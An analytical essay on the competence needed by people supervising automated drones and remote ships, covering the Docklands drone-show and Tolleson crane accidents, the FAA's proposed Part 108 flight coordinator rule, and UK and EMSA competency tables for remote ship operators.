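The supervisor saw the circling about ten seconds after the motors started but took another 67 seconds to try a command. The crew had seen the symptoms but had not connected them to the wind. The Honeywell pilots who had been away had similar trouble combining information they already had.

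The error messages didn't make the connection easy to see. The software reported a drone as out of position when it was more than 0.8 metres from its target, and the supervisor was supposed to monitor this error and step in only if the gap kept growing. That is sensible for one drone. But when 50 or more report the same error within seconds of take-off, they probably share a cause, and two neighbours 1.5 metres apart can touch if each drifts 0.8 metres towards the other. The software didn't warn the crew of either problem.

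| Command | Effect | When it stopped being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the launch | Keeps the swarm on the ground | At 6:30:15 |
| Land | Brings each drone straight down | Once the swarm was over the water, if the aim was to save it |
| Hold | Keeps each drone where it is | Once the wind was too strong for the motors |
| Return to launch | Sends a drone back to the launch site | Risky for the whole swarm from the start, because drones could collide; impossible for a drone out of contact |
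| Motor cut-off | Drops a drone at once | Once the controller lost contact; it could protect people but not the drone |

The ATSB did not test whether landing the swarm or holding it above the wharf would have saved it. The drones were already struggling at 9.9 metres per second, and ten layers descending together might have collided. Even so, both options were much better then than a minute later. As the swarm moved out, the displayed wind speed rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds. Wind force grows with the square of wind speed, so the drones faced about five times the force they would have met at their wind limit.

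When the hold command arrived, most drones accepted it but could not carry it out. The manufacturer found that in this wind the motors, even at full power, couldn't maintain both position and altitude. The drones stayed where they were but sank slowly into the harbour, while the station still listed them as holding. Elsewhere the ATSB attributes most of the descents to automatic failsafes, but its recording shows little sign of a change of mode.

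The supervisor also used flight termination once, probably rightly, ordering the copilot to cut the motors of a drone that had flown away from the group. The supervisor had left 47 to 54 metres between the edge of the flying area and a public jetty, although the operator's rules required 70. That requirement assumed wind within the limit. The ATSB calculated that in twice that wind the gap should have been more than 100 metres, so a supervisor who lost track of the wind could not tell who was at risk.

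### The number in the corner of the screen

The wind figures in the timeline were in the top right corner of the supervisor's screen throughout the flight. The software calculated them from the drones' tilt, motor speed and distance from their planned positions, and displayed the highest wind speed affecting any connected drone. Neither crew member knew the readout existed. The supervisor learned of it afterwards from a colleague, and told the ATSB that seeing the wind exceed the limit would probably have been enough to end the show.

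The crew had a gap in airspace awareness because they had never acquired the systems knowledge they needed. The wind readout came with version 3 of the software, which the operator received around April 2023. The pilots had formal training on the earlier version, but for version 3 they got a document on installation and some of the changes, then tried the software themselves. At least one pilot found the wind readout, but the operator had no way of checking whether the others had.

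The periodic tests would not have caught this problem soon. They were due every 12 months, or every 24 for a pilot who had flown at least four shows, and a software change did not trigger a new one. The supervisor's next test was due in October 2024. The supervisor had flown 32 training flights and shows on these drones, about six hours in total, and had rehearsed this show four days earlier. A record of recent practice would have looked excellent, but the operator had never cancelled a show because of wind, so the practice had not included that decision, which was the one the supervisor most needed to make.

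The software gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. The ATSB counted this as a factor that increased risk but not as a cause, because the crew knew about neither the wind readout nor the excess wind, and an alert would have had to make them aware of both. That seems too cautious, since the crew could have understood a message such as "wind 9.9, limit 8" without knowing about the readout. But they had already seen drones circling and dozens of position errors and had let the show go on, so an alert might have led only to a slightly earlier hold. The ATSB still recommended adding one, which the manufacturer said was technically possible and under discussion.

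The supervisor's workload explains much of the rest. The mast of a moored boat stood in the swarm's path, so the supervisor had to move the whole show, a procedure they had never used. This took 18 of the last 30 minutes because a colleague had to explain the procedure by phone; someone familiar with it would have needed about five. The copilot had flown one show in six months and described themselves as "rusty", so the supervisor also dealt with the client, the support crew and the radio. These tasks left the supervisor very little attention for the wind.

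The crew also had little time to wait, because the harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes from 6:30 and the show needed ten. The client wanted an answer, and the operator's new chief executive had travelled to watch. The copilot was assisting the supervisor but was senior to them in the company, as the operator's chief remote pilot, and repeatedly said conditions were fine. The last checklist item was a question about the supervisor's confidence, and the supervisor answered "terrified". The answer may have been partly a joke, but no step in the procedure required the crew to delay because of it.

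The operator has since begun testing the wind with a single drone, banned interruptions before launch, and required the crew to decide at several points in the launch sequence whether to continue. It also now requires two pilots approved by the regulator. These changes mostly give the supervisor better information and time to think about it, which probably helps more than telling supervisors to watch the wind. But shows have continued to fail, and the ATSB is investigating the loss of 89 drones at a display over Sydney Harbour in May 2026 (ATSB, 2026).

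### A crane that went up after the morning check

On October 1, 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones, each weighing about 80 pounds, hit the same crane nine minutes apart in Tolleson, a suburb of Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. Unlike at Docklands, where the information was on the screen, the system may not have contained any information about the crane. NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) factual report on the first drone.

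Amazon assigned ground surveillance crews to look for obstacles by scanning the area from a rooftop each morning and again around midday. On the morning of the collision, they scanned at about 6:58 and found no obstacles. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, about 1.25 miles from the drones' base. The first drone hit it at 9:49, in calm, clear weather.

The drone's route was planned at about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator said the top of the boom was at about 197 feet. Even if both figures were exact, the drone would have cleared the boom by only three feet. The operator estimated that the drones struck lower, at 150 to 165 feet, which doesn't match the flight data, but none of these figures gives a safe clearance. The crane could have extended to 300 feet.

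Between the two daily scans, the company's knowledge of the skyline was up to five hours old. The FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024) assessed a plan for as many as 469 flights a day from the site, which would mean more than 230 flights for each scan. The crane had reached the building site at 5:30, before the scan, but was still folded. It is not known whether anyone on the roof could have seen it. A folded crane was not yet an obstruction, but an observer who considered what might be standing there by nine o'clock would have had a reason to phone the site.

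### What the drones could detect

Amazon had described its drones as able to avoid hazards on their own. Aviation Today (2019) quoted its claim that an earlier model would detect obstructions and other aircraft, unlike a "blind autonomous" design. FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* reported that the onboard system could avoid planes, helicopters, balloons and other obstacles. The FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a consultant's study from the month before the crash, calls the MK30 "independently safe".

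Nothing in the flight data suggests that the first drone reacted to the crane. The drone held its heading and height until the data stopped about 150 feet from it, a distance the drone would cover in roughly a second and a half at top cruising speed. The second drone's track, in NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), ends with a drop from 200 feet to 60 in four seconds. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* called it unclear whether the drop came before the impact. The impact probably caused the drop, because the drone was flying east and its last position was about 160 feet east of the crane. The timing is also close to free fall, in which an object drops 140 feet in about three seconds.

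The NTSB's factual report gives no probable cause and does not describe the sensors, so it does not establish why the drones failed to avoid the boom. Amazon completed its own review sooner and, according to AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*, was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had a fault. The company said it would change its procedures to account for moving obstacles. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that deliveries would resume two days after the crash.

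If Amazon is right that everything worked as designed, the design cannot be relied on to detect a crane boom in clear weather; otherwise, something failed. Either way, a supervisor should treat a route as clear of obstacles only if somebody has checked it recently. Thin cables are evidently a problem too. FLYING reported that an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, that November while climbing away from a delivery, and then landed itself. A year later another Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage near Detroit, which federal regulators are investigating (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*).

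### The seven minutes before the second drone left

The first collision was hard for a supervisor to prevent, but the second should have been easier. The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03, and the second drone left the base more than seven minutes later, at 9:56:25, on much the same route. Keeping it on the ground would have meant a short wait for a customer.

The factual report doesn't cover what the supervisors saw or did in those minutes. They presumably had some indication that the first drone had stopped reporting, but a drone that has lost its link may still be flying its stored route safely, and on a screen it can look the same as one that has crashed. A supervisor who had seen many brief dropouts might reasonably have expected the drone to reappear. Alternatively, an alert may have come up on a workstation where nobody had the authority to stop departures, or the second flight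 may have gone ahead automatically.

Whatever the explanation, a supervisor should hold a departure on very little evidence. If a drone goes silent at 200 feet on a clear, calm morning, something may be wrong with that part of the route. The next drone should wait or go another way until somebody has accounted for the first, even if the supervisor doesn't know that a crane is there. The crane operator had felt the first impact and was looking at the wreckage when the second drone arrived, but had no evident way of telling Amazon in time.

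AOPA, the US pilots' association, commented to the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate a "systemic problem". That is fair, although it does not establish which part of the system failed. The design may also have limited a supervisor's power to help. Willoughby's *Automated MK27 delivery drones will be as safe as human control* reported that humans would be unable to intervene if the earlier model aborted its mission because of disruption at the delivery site. However, somebody must be able to stop a drone from taking off.

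### What displays and data leave out

A pilot looking out of a cockpit window sees a crane whether or not it is in a database, but a supervisor sees only what somebody chose to measure. Each piece of information the supervisor receives was therefore measured at a particular place and time, and there are things it cannot show.

| Information | What it covered | What it left out | Age when it mattered |
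|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld wind meter, Docklands | Wind on the wharf | Wind at show height | 13 minutes at launch |
| Wind readout, Docklands | Strongest wind met by any connected drone | Anything before take-off | Live |
| Essendon forecast | Wind at an airport six nautical miles away | Local gusts over the harbour | More than three hours at launch |
| Rooftop scan, Tolleson | Obstacles standing at 6:58 | Anything put up later | Nearly three hours at the first impact |

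Traffic displays have similar gaps. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), explains that drones can use ADS-B to detect crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. ADS-B doesn't detect a crane or an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. An empty area on the display may therefore be clear, or it may contain something that isn't transmitting. To tell the difference, the supervisor has to know which sources feed the display.

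The faster something can change, the sooner information about it goes out of date. A three-hour-old survey is fine for hills but may not be for a building site. At Docklands the wind could double in 40 seconds, so a reading from 13 minutes earlier was useful mainly as a warning of how little margin there was.

To notice that a limit is approaching, a supervisor needs to know the current value, the limit and the rate of change. The supervisor at Docklands knew the first two before launch, at least for ground level, and the margin was about 1 metre per second. In flight, the readout rose by almost 2 metres per second in ten seconds. Someone watching it could have seen that the swarm was over its limit and that the wind was getting worse, but they would have had little chance of acting within 46 seconds unless they had already decided what to do at 8 metres per second.

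### Telling awareness from equipment and planning

In both accidents, the aircraft met something that nobody had allowed for. A useful test of whether either was a failure of awareness is whether an attentive supervisor with the same screens and authority could have prevented the loss.

Better supervisor training probably would not have saved the first drone at Tolleson, because it would not have put the crane on the supervisors' displays. The failure was in planning, since two scans a day can miss a crane that takes half an hour to put up, and possibly in equipment, if the sensors should have detected the boom. A well-trained supervisor could probably have saved the second drone, provided they could see that the first had gone silent and could stop the next departure.

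The causes at Docklands were more mixed. The drones worked, and the ATSB ruled out interference with their satellite positioning. The main equipment shortcoming was the lack of a wind alert. Planning fell short because nobody taught the new software, no checklist mentioned the test drone, and the harbour closure had only five minutes of slack. Awareness also failed after launch, because the crew did not read the wind display or recognise what the position errors had in common.

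Before launch, however, the supervisor's awareness was fairly good. The supervisor knew the reading was close to the limit and suspected the wind was stronger higher up, and the ATSB listed launching with that knowledge among the causes. The supervisor's judgement failed under time pressure and pressure from a client and a senior colleague. The ATSB also suggested that the low risk to the crew may have changed how they saw the danger. A better display would have helped the supervisor after 6:30, but there was already good reason to keep the swarm on the ground at 6:29.

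## The proposed US rule for drone flight coordinators

The crew at Docklands had a hand controller as well as a screen of commands. Under Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in August 2025, the person supervising a drone would have no manual controls and would not need a pilot's certificate. The FAA proposed to let the companies that operate the drones decide much of what this person should know.

### Which flights the rule would cover

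Part 108 covers drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Companies can already make such flights, but they need individual waivers from the existing drone rule, Part 107. *Part 108 Explained*, a guide by the training company Pilot Institute, gives the example of a pipeline operator with 20 separate waivers for its inspections. The FAA (2025) proposed replacing this system with a standard approval process for package delivery, farming, surveying and several other uses.

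The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") puts the ceiling at 400 feet above the ground and the maximum weight at 1,320 pounds, including the load, for certain aircraft. Pilot Institute puts the weight limit for delivery drones at 55 pounds if the company has a permit, which is the simpler kind of approval, and 110 pounds if it has an operating certificate. The heaviest aircraft would mainly spray crops, survey land, or make training and test flights.

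The ban on carrying people would remain, as the law firm DLA Piper explained in *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), so the rule would not apply to Wisk's air taxi. It also would not apply to Reliable's converted Caravan, which weighs several times the limit. Amazon's 80-pound MK30, the type that hit the crane in Tolleson, falls between the two weight limits for delivery drones, so Amazon would need a certificate. The FAA would require certificate holders to develop a training programme and a safety management system, an organised way of finding and reducing risks. A delivery company with a permit could fly up to 100 lighter drones with less scrutiny.

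The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on December 3 that the White House office that reviews new regulations had been examining the final version since July 10. Congress required the FAA to issue the final rule within 16 months of publishing the proposal, by December 7. The agency had published the proposal more than ten months after its deadline. The final text may differ from the proposal, which drew just over a million public comments.

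### Two jobs without a pilot's certificate

The proposal would create two posts, the flight coordinator and the operations supervisor. The flight coordinator is a supervisor of the kind described so far, who oversees the aircraft in flight and intervenes if necessary. The operations supervisor, despite the title, is more of a manager, who is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation and makes sure that everyone in it has the right training and knowledge. Neither would need a pilot's certificate from the FAA, but both would have to pass a government security check.

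Coordinators would use what the proposal calls "simplified user interaction", which DLA Piper (2025) described as giving high-level commands through an automated system. The drone would have to keep itself stable in normal and abnormal conditions, including bad weather or an equipment failure.

One coordinator could supervise several drones. The FAA would evaluate each company's plan for this individually, and according to Pilot Institute, manufacturers would have to state in their manuals how many aircraft a coordinator can handle. Software would do much of the remaining work. Approved data services could keep drones apart, and each drone would automatically avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. A coordinator would presumably need to notice when one of these services fails, since companies would have to report such failures to the FAA.

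### What a coordinator would have to know

The firmest requirement is for experience. A new coordinator would need at least five hours operating the specific make and model, supervised by a qualified coordinator or the operations supervisor, and then five hours in every 12 months to stay current. Most of the other requirements apply to the company, which would decide how to share the work among its staff. The table sorts the requirements under the four competencies. Its last column lists the points that the FAA's fact sheet and Pilot Institute's guide leave open, which the company would probably settle.

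| Competency | What the proposal would require | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Systems knowledge | Five supervised hours on the make and model, then five hours a year; a manufacturer's manual with procedures and limitations | Whether the hours include any failures; whether a software update calls for new training; any test of the contingency logic |
| Airspace awareness | A company that knows the restrictions along the route, reviews official notices, and identifies and reduces hazards | How much of this the coordinator does personally; how much weather knowledge the job needs; how often somebody rechecks for obstacles |
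| Contingency decision-making | Company procedures for lost link and other emergencies; a coordinator who intervenes if necessary | When intervention is necessary; how often coordinators practise it; how quickly they must decide |
| Judgement | An operations supervisor who makes sure that staff are properly trained and knowledgeable | What good judgement consists of, and how anyone would teach or test it |

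The list is much less extensive than the competency lists for remote ship operators. Its requirements are mostly things a company can count or file, such as hours flown and manuals written. It covers contingency decision-making mainly through procedures, but a coordinator still has to recognise which procedure applies and when to start it.

Five hours is also very little exposure to anything unusual. Suppose that a delivery flight lasts 15 minutes, that a new coordinator watches one drone at a time, and that one flight in 200 needs a decision. Five hours covers 20 flights, so the chance of meeting at least one such decision is

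1 − (199 ÷ 200)²⁰ ≈ 0.095.

On these invented figures, about nine in ten coordinators would qualify without having made an unplanned decision, unless a trainer staged one in a simulator or on a practice flight. A full-time coordinator would soon gain this experience, watching 200 flights and making about one unplanned decision in a 50-hour week, the most the proposal would allow. But if a contingency came up only once in 20,000 flights, even a full-time coordinator would wait about two years for one, while easily meeting the yearly minimum.

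The accidents described earlier suggest that hours on an aircraft are a poor guide to competence. The Docklands and Watchkeeper WK006 supervisors both had more than five hours on their aircraft, so a five-hour rule would not have stopped either from working that day. It also would not have led to training on the wind readout that the Docklands crew missed, because the software had changed without a change in make or model.

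Pilot Institute reports that recreational users would be exempt from the five-hour experience requirement and would not need an operations supervisor, although they could fly a drone of up to 55 pounds as far as 10 nautical miles away. They could fly only one at a time, and hobbyists are under less pressure than a delivery company because they can choose when to fly. Still, they would be the least prepared coordinators and would have no colleague to ask.

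The proposal would also limit working time to 14 hours a day and require 10 hours of unbroken rest in every 24. These limits should reduce fatigue, but not the loss of attention that Bainbridge expected in people who only watch, which could begin hours before a coordinator reaches the daily limit.

The record-keeping rules may help coordinators stay competent more than the FAA intended. Companies would have to record who was assigned to each flight and what training each person had. They would also have to report unplanned or precautionary landings and losses of communication. A company could match these records to see when each coordinator last dealt with a lost link, and arrange practice for those who had not dealt with one for a long time. Reports of precautionary landings would also capture some interventions that ended well, which accident investigations miss. However, successful holds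 and well-timed refusals to launch would usually go unreported.

### Why the FAA would drop the certificate

The FAA explains its choice in the preamble to the proposal, which DroneXL (2025) quoted. The pilot of a crewed aircraft is responsible for controlling the flight and keeping it safe from the flight deck. As drones become more autonomous, the pilot has less to do. The industry has come to "rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight", so the FAA considered a pilot's certificate inconsistent with these aircraft and the way companies would operate them.

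The FAA would still require someone to be responsible, but it would rely mainly on manufacturers and operating companies. Manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry-agreed standards and keep records of their safety in service. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes a matching change in training. Instead of individual pilots being licensed, companies would train people for particular roles and repeat the training regularly.

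This approach has considerable merit. No coordinator could have reacted in time to Watchkeeper's false touchdown a few metres above the runway, but better software would have prevented it. A national exam would not have taught the Docklands crew about the wind readout, because no general exam covers one manufacturer's new screen. Company training can cover such details, and supervised hours on the actual model teach them better than a licence earned on another aircraft.

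The argument is weaker on the knowledge that every coordinator needs. Candidates for the existing Part 107 certificate for commercial drone pilots take a written test but no flight test. The written test's subjects include airspace, the effects of weather, emergency procedures and decision-making. It has never tested manual flying, the skill that automation gives the FAA a good reason not to test. If the FAA drops the written test for coordinators, it will remove the part of a pilot's preparation that automation has not replaced.

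Aircraft dispatchers, who plan airline flights and monitor them from the ground, are a useful comparison. In the United States they share responsibility for a flight with its captain and need an FAA certificate, even though they never touch the controls. Drawing on experience as a licensed dispatcher, Duquette argued in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* that the proposal should demand more accountability from anyone trusted with operational decisions. The FAA could fairly answer that an airliner full of passengers justifies more checks than a drone carrying a parcel. That answer is convincing for a small drone over farmland, but less so near crowds. Under the proposal, a company with an operating certificate and better equipment to avoid other aircraft could fly within half a mile of a group of 2,500 people.

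The FAA would also require coordinators to intervene when necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety no longer depends much on intervention. Coordinators may rarely need to act, but when they do, it will be because the technology could not handle the situation. Handling such situations takes more competence than supervising an ordinary flight.

A company may also fail to teach what it does not know, as the US Air Force probably did with the Global Hawk's go-around rule and the British Army with Watchkeeper's landing logic. An outside exam on airspace, weather and decision-making, combined with company training on the particular aircraft, would guard against more of these gaps than either alone. Drone U's *Part 108* argues against a separate federal certificate for these flights because it could burden small businesses. That is a real drawback, but a written test would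 probably be among the cheaper ways to reduce the risk.

### The dispute over manual control

The loss of manual control drew more protest than the certificate. DLA Piper reported that industry groups and many operators warned the FAA that simplified user interaction would effectively rule out the traditional practice of a pilot controlling the drone throughout.

Part of this objection is about money. In Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update*, a speaker named Sugahara said that a drone with manual control would not qualify, so existing pilots would have to buy new aircraft. DJI's *Part 108 can unlock BVLOS. Lets make sure it works for everyone* calls for a balance between automation and manual control, on the grounds that people fly most of today's drones with remote controllers. DJI makes such drones, so it has an interest in the outcome. Separately, the proposal would accept only aircraft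 made in the United States or in countries that have a suitable agreement with the United States, which would exclude DJI, according to Pilot Institute.

The safety objection is that software sometimes fails, and a person with a controller may be able to save the drone or steer it away from people. Drone U argues that removing the pilot's manual control "contradicts safety fundamentals", though it supports company-run training. These positions are compatible, but if manual control is kept for emergencies, someone has to teach it thoroughly and make sure people stay in practice, and small companies would have to pay for that too.

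The airline pilots whose manual flying skills held up fairly well in the simulator studies had learned them thoroughly early in their careers. A coordinator with five hours on a drone that flies itself would not have that foundation. In an emergency, the coordinator would have to take over an unfamiliar task remotely, with a camera view at best. Wisk designed its own workstation to avoid this sudden switch from watching to flying.

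A controller would also be useless during a lost link, and would not help much with a fault as fast as the one near Lone Pine. A coordinator with several drones would have to neglect the rest to fly one by hand. Commercial UAV News similarly describes needing a pilot for every drone as a bottleneck for large delivery networks and long inspection flights.

These replies are stronger for large automated fleets than for a single drone inspecting a bridge, where a trained pilot has only one aircraft to think about and may judge better than the software how close to go. DroneXL (2025) published a counter-proposal for such flights. It would leave the FAA's plan for autonomous drones largely unchanged and add a separate option for low-risk flights under manual control or on simple preprogrammed routes. A certificated pilot would be responsible for each flight and would always be able to take part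 in controlling it.

That division seems sensible. Manual control is worth keeping where the person in charge has learned to use it and has time to do so. Giving a fleet coordinator a control stick would mostly let an unpractised person intervene badly. The coordinator would benefit more from a reliable hold, a choice of landing sites and a way to stop further departures.

### Aircraft missing from the coordinator's screen

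Daleo reported that AOPA and the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, feared that the proposal would put crewed aircraft at greater risk. According to Pilot Institute, AOPA and others have objected particularly strongly to the right-of-way rules.

Drones must currently give way to every crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, they would still give way to aircraft that are broadcasting their position, arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around larger airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a low-flying aircraft that wasn't broadcasting its position would have to give way to the drone.

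This would make airspace awareness harder for the coordinator in the places where the drone has priority. The FAA would require drones to detect aircraft that broadcast their position, but would require them to detect other aircraft only over the most crowded areas. Elsewhere, a farm aircraft without a transmitter could therefore go undetected by the drone and not appear on the coordinator's screen. The farm aircraft's pilot would have the legal duty to keep clear, but would have to spot a small drone against the ground in time.

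The right-of-way rule would settle who was at fault after a collision but do little to prevent one. A coordinator with local knowledge could do more, for example by finding out when a neighbouring farm expects a spraying aircraft and routing the drones elsewhere that morning. The proposal would require companies to identify hazards along the route, which could include spraying flights, but a company could decide that checking official notices is enough. Ryan noted that GAO has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft will communicate and avoid each other.

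In January 2026, the FAA invited further comments in a notice titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The agency asked specifically about right of way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible. It did not single out coordinators' training or manual control.

### Three non-pilots against three pilots

The same month, the FAA published a study, *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle* (Martos and Duerksen, 2026), that seems to support its confidence in people without a pilot's certificate. Martos and Duerksen simulated a remotely piloted aircraft that takes off vertically and is similar in size and performance to a Cessna Caravan and a Bell 206 helicopter. They did the work for the FAA, but it does not represent FAA policy, and an aircraft of that size would be far too heavy for Part 108.

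Three licensed pilots flew the simulator with a display modelled on those in current light aircraft and controls similar to an F-35B fighter's. All were qualified to fly on instruments, but none had flown a remotely piloted aircraft or one of this type. Three people who had flown only as airline passengers used a system called EZ-Fly. Its hand control sets the path the aircraft will follow, and the computer calculates how to tilt the aircraft and adjust its power. EZ-Fly also handles system failures automatically and has a display built around the flight path.

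The pilots and non-pilots flew the same instrument departure and approach, with the same planned failures. Martos and Duerksen also included battery failures. They compared how far each person strayed from the planned track and height, and how well each held a hover and a heading. The non-pilots flew more safely and precisely than the pilots, and handled the emergencies more successfully.

The result is good evidence that a beginner can fly accurately with enough automation, but it does not show that beginners are better than pilots, because no pilot used EZ-Fly and no beginner used the other system. To separate the effect of experience from the effect of the equipment, the researchers would have needed to test some pilots and non-pilots on the same controls. The pilots might have done better still with EZ-Fly, or their habits might have got in the way.

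The groups were also tiny. Six people can form 20 different groups of three, so equally capable non-pilots would still take all three top places by luck about one time in 20. The simplest explanation is that EZ-Fly was easier to use, as its designers intended. It had an even greater advantage in the emergencies, because the computer dealt with failures that the pilots had to handle themselves. The non-pilots' higher success rate may therefore be due more to the software than to their decisions.

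In another task, all three pilots failed to calculate the aircraft's weight and balance correctly without software. Martos and Duerksen suspected that requirements such as doing this calculation by hand had become irrelevant to real flying. The pilots' failure fits that view, but it could also be the kind of skill decay Volz measured. Asking the pilots to find a loading error in a finished calculation would have tested more directly whether they could still check a computer's answer.

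The main difficulty in applying this test to flight coordinators is that the non-pilots still had a hand control and a path to follow, and the test measured how closely they followed it. A coordinator leaves path-following to the aircraft and has to decide whether the path is still the right one. Someone could score well on every measure of precision while flying towards a landing site that has just closed.

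A test of judgement would give everyone the same automated aircraft and vary the situation. A storm might approach a distant landing site that has free space, while a nearer site has only one pad. Or a drone might stop reporting shortly before another is due to leave on the same route. Researchers would compare what people chose, when they chose it and which facts they checked first. The precision results do not help predict whether pilots would do better because they have seen more weather, or worse because they are used to having a controller in their hands.

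Martos and Duerksen recommended removing some existing requirements, adding other knowledge and skills for remote pilots, and creating a new licence category for advanced automation. They did not conclude that operators of highly automated aircraft could do without a licence. Their aircraft is much larger than a delivery drone, so the FAA could reasonably ask less of a flight coordinator. But the study supports changing what the exam covers more than it supports having no exam.

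## Written competency lists for remote ship operators and remote pilots

If regulators took manual flying out of a supervisor's exam, they would have to decide what to test instead. Ship regulators have already done much of this work in their competency lists for remote operators. A remote ship operator monitors a vessel from a control centre on shore. The vessel may steer itself and may have nobody aboard. The operator can usually take over and steer by hand, which the supervisor of a fully autonomous aircraft can't do. But steering is only a small part of the lists, and most of the other entries apply to aircraft with little change.

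### How the UK tables work

The UK government's 2025 *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* is the main example. Its tables for operators who stand watch contain 98 entries under eleven broad competences. Each entry states what the operator must know or do, how a candidate may demonstrate it, and the criterion for success. The table below gives shortened versions of five entries.

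| Competence | What the operator must know or do | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the safety of remote operations | Explain the responsibility to intervene in automated functions | Explains what the automation can and can't do; recognises when to intervene |
| Monitor the safety of remote operations | Explain how to judge whether information reaching the control centre is reliable | Assesses it critically before acting; recognises when it isn't good enough to act on |
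| Monitor the connection with the vessel | Explain how a degraded connection affects control and monitoring | Identifies which functions suffer and what to do |
| Respond to system failures | Apply failure mode and effects analysis to the control centre, network and vessel | Applies it correctly during failures |
| Respond to system failures | Put the vessel into a safe state | Follows the procedure |

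All 98 entries have the same method of demonstration, which is evidence from one or more of an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training and an examination. This is loose enough that a training provider could test the use of an emergency stop in a written exam. The tables set no time limits and no interval for retesting. About two-thirds of the entries begin with a verb such as "explain" or "identify", which suits a written exam, but an operator who can explain the duty to intervene may still fail to intervene at the right time.

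The watch operator only has to explain the duty to step in when an automated control system has exceeded safe limits. The *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* lists the action itself in its management-level tables. Neither set of tables has a separate criterion for leaving the automation alone. An assessor could infer one from the requirement to recognise when to intervene, but a trainer working from the tables would naturally write exercises in which the automation fails and the operator should step in. A candidate who stepped in every time would do well in those exercises, but might also have cut the engine of Watchkeeper WK050 during its go-around.

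The entry on reliable information would have helped the Docklands crew, who measured the wind at the wrong height. A related criterion is that the operator doesn't act on "scanty information". Applying this as a general rule is risky for aircraft, because very little evidence is enough to justify a precaution with little downside, such as holding the second Amazon drone on the ground in Arizona.

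Sixteen entries deal with the connection between ship and shore, and they treat a degraded connection separately from a lost one. A degraded connection can be harder to notice because the operator still has a picture, though it may be late or incomplete. The operator has to work out the delay and correct the displayed position for it. During a five-second delay, a ship at 12 knots moves about 30 metres and an aircraft at 120 knots moves about 300. The operator must also stop the job if it needs more bandwidth than is safely available. This is one of the clearer criteria in the tables, since an assessor can see whether the operator stopped.

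Failure mode and effects analysis is normally a design method in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace how each failure affects the rest of the system. The UK tables call for operators to apply it during a live failure. Nobody could complete a full analysis in a few minutes, so operators presumably need to know the results beforehand and use them to locate the fault.

In the crash of the Global Hawk aircraft at Grand Forks, for example, a supervisor who had traced the effects of a frozen workstation in advance would have known to cut the link at once. The UK tables list failures in the control centre separately from failures on the vessel, which encourages this kind of reasoning.

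A safe state is a condition that a vessel enters when it can't safely continue. The operator must know its purpose, notice when the vessel has entered it, command it, explain what to do next, and recover the vessel afterwards. The operator must also keep watching nearby traffic and hazards in the meantime. A supervisor could learn the same skills for an aircraft's hold. The list entry on recovery is especially useful because a hold also needs a planned end.

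Other entries require ship operators to explain how to install a software update or go back to the previous version, and to record which version is running. An entry requiring them to explain what had changed would have been more useful to the Docklands crew.

### Separate roles for monitoring and steering

The UK tables assign both monitoring and steering to watch operators. Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) divided the work between different people in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). (MASS stands for "maritime autonomous surface ships".) A remote navigator monitors, a remote senior navigator takes direct control, and a remote fleet supervisor oversees the ships and can also take direct control. According to EMSA's summary, the study included workshops and interviews with more than 40 experts,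 38 task analyses, and three sample voyages by a ferry, a feeder ship and a bulk carrier.

This division would suit a company with many aircraft, because most staff would need only the monitoring skills. But the competence tables don't fully separate these roles. The remote navigator, whose job is monitoring, must be able to take over manual control "in all situations". The fleet supervisor has no separate table and needs the same qualification as a senior navigator. Overseeing several ships is a different skill from steering one well, and supervisors may not be trained in it if they share the navigators' table. The closest entry to this skill requires senior staff to get "quickly into the loop" and adapt to the vessel involved, much as an aircraft supervisor must when switching to another aircraft that is in trouble.

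Jung and colleagues gave each item a level. Judging by the verbs, level 2 means explaining something, 3 applying it, 4 analysing it and 5 evaluating it. Some of the level 4 items are more demanding than comparable items in the UK tables. For example, the navigator must check whether the automation is meeting its objectives and assess how different pieces of information depend on each other. The Watchkeeper crews needed to assess such dependencies to interpret their landing messages. But Jung and colleagues' tables have no column for methods or criteria, so an assessor would have to devise the test.

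### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on July 1 but is voluntary, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). IMO plans to gather experience with it, adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring that version into force in January 2032. The code applies to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume (US Coast Guard, 2026).

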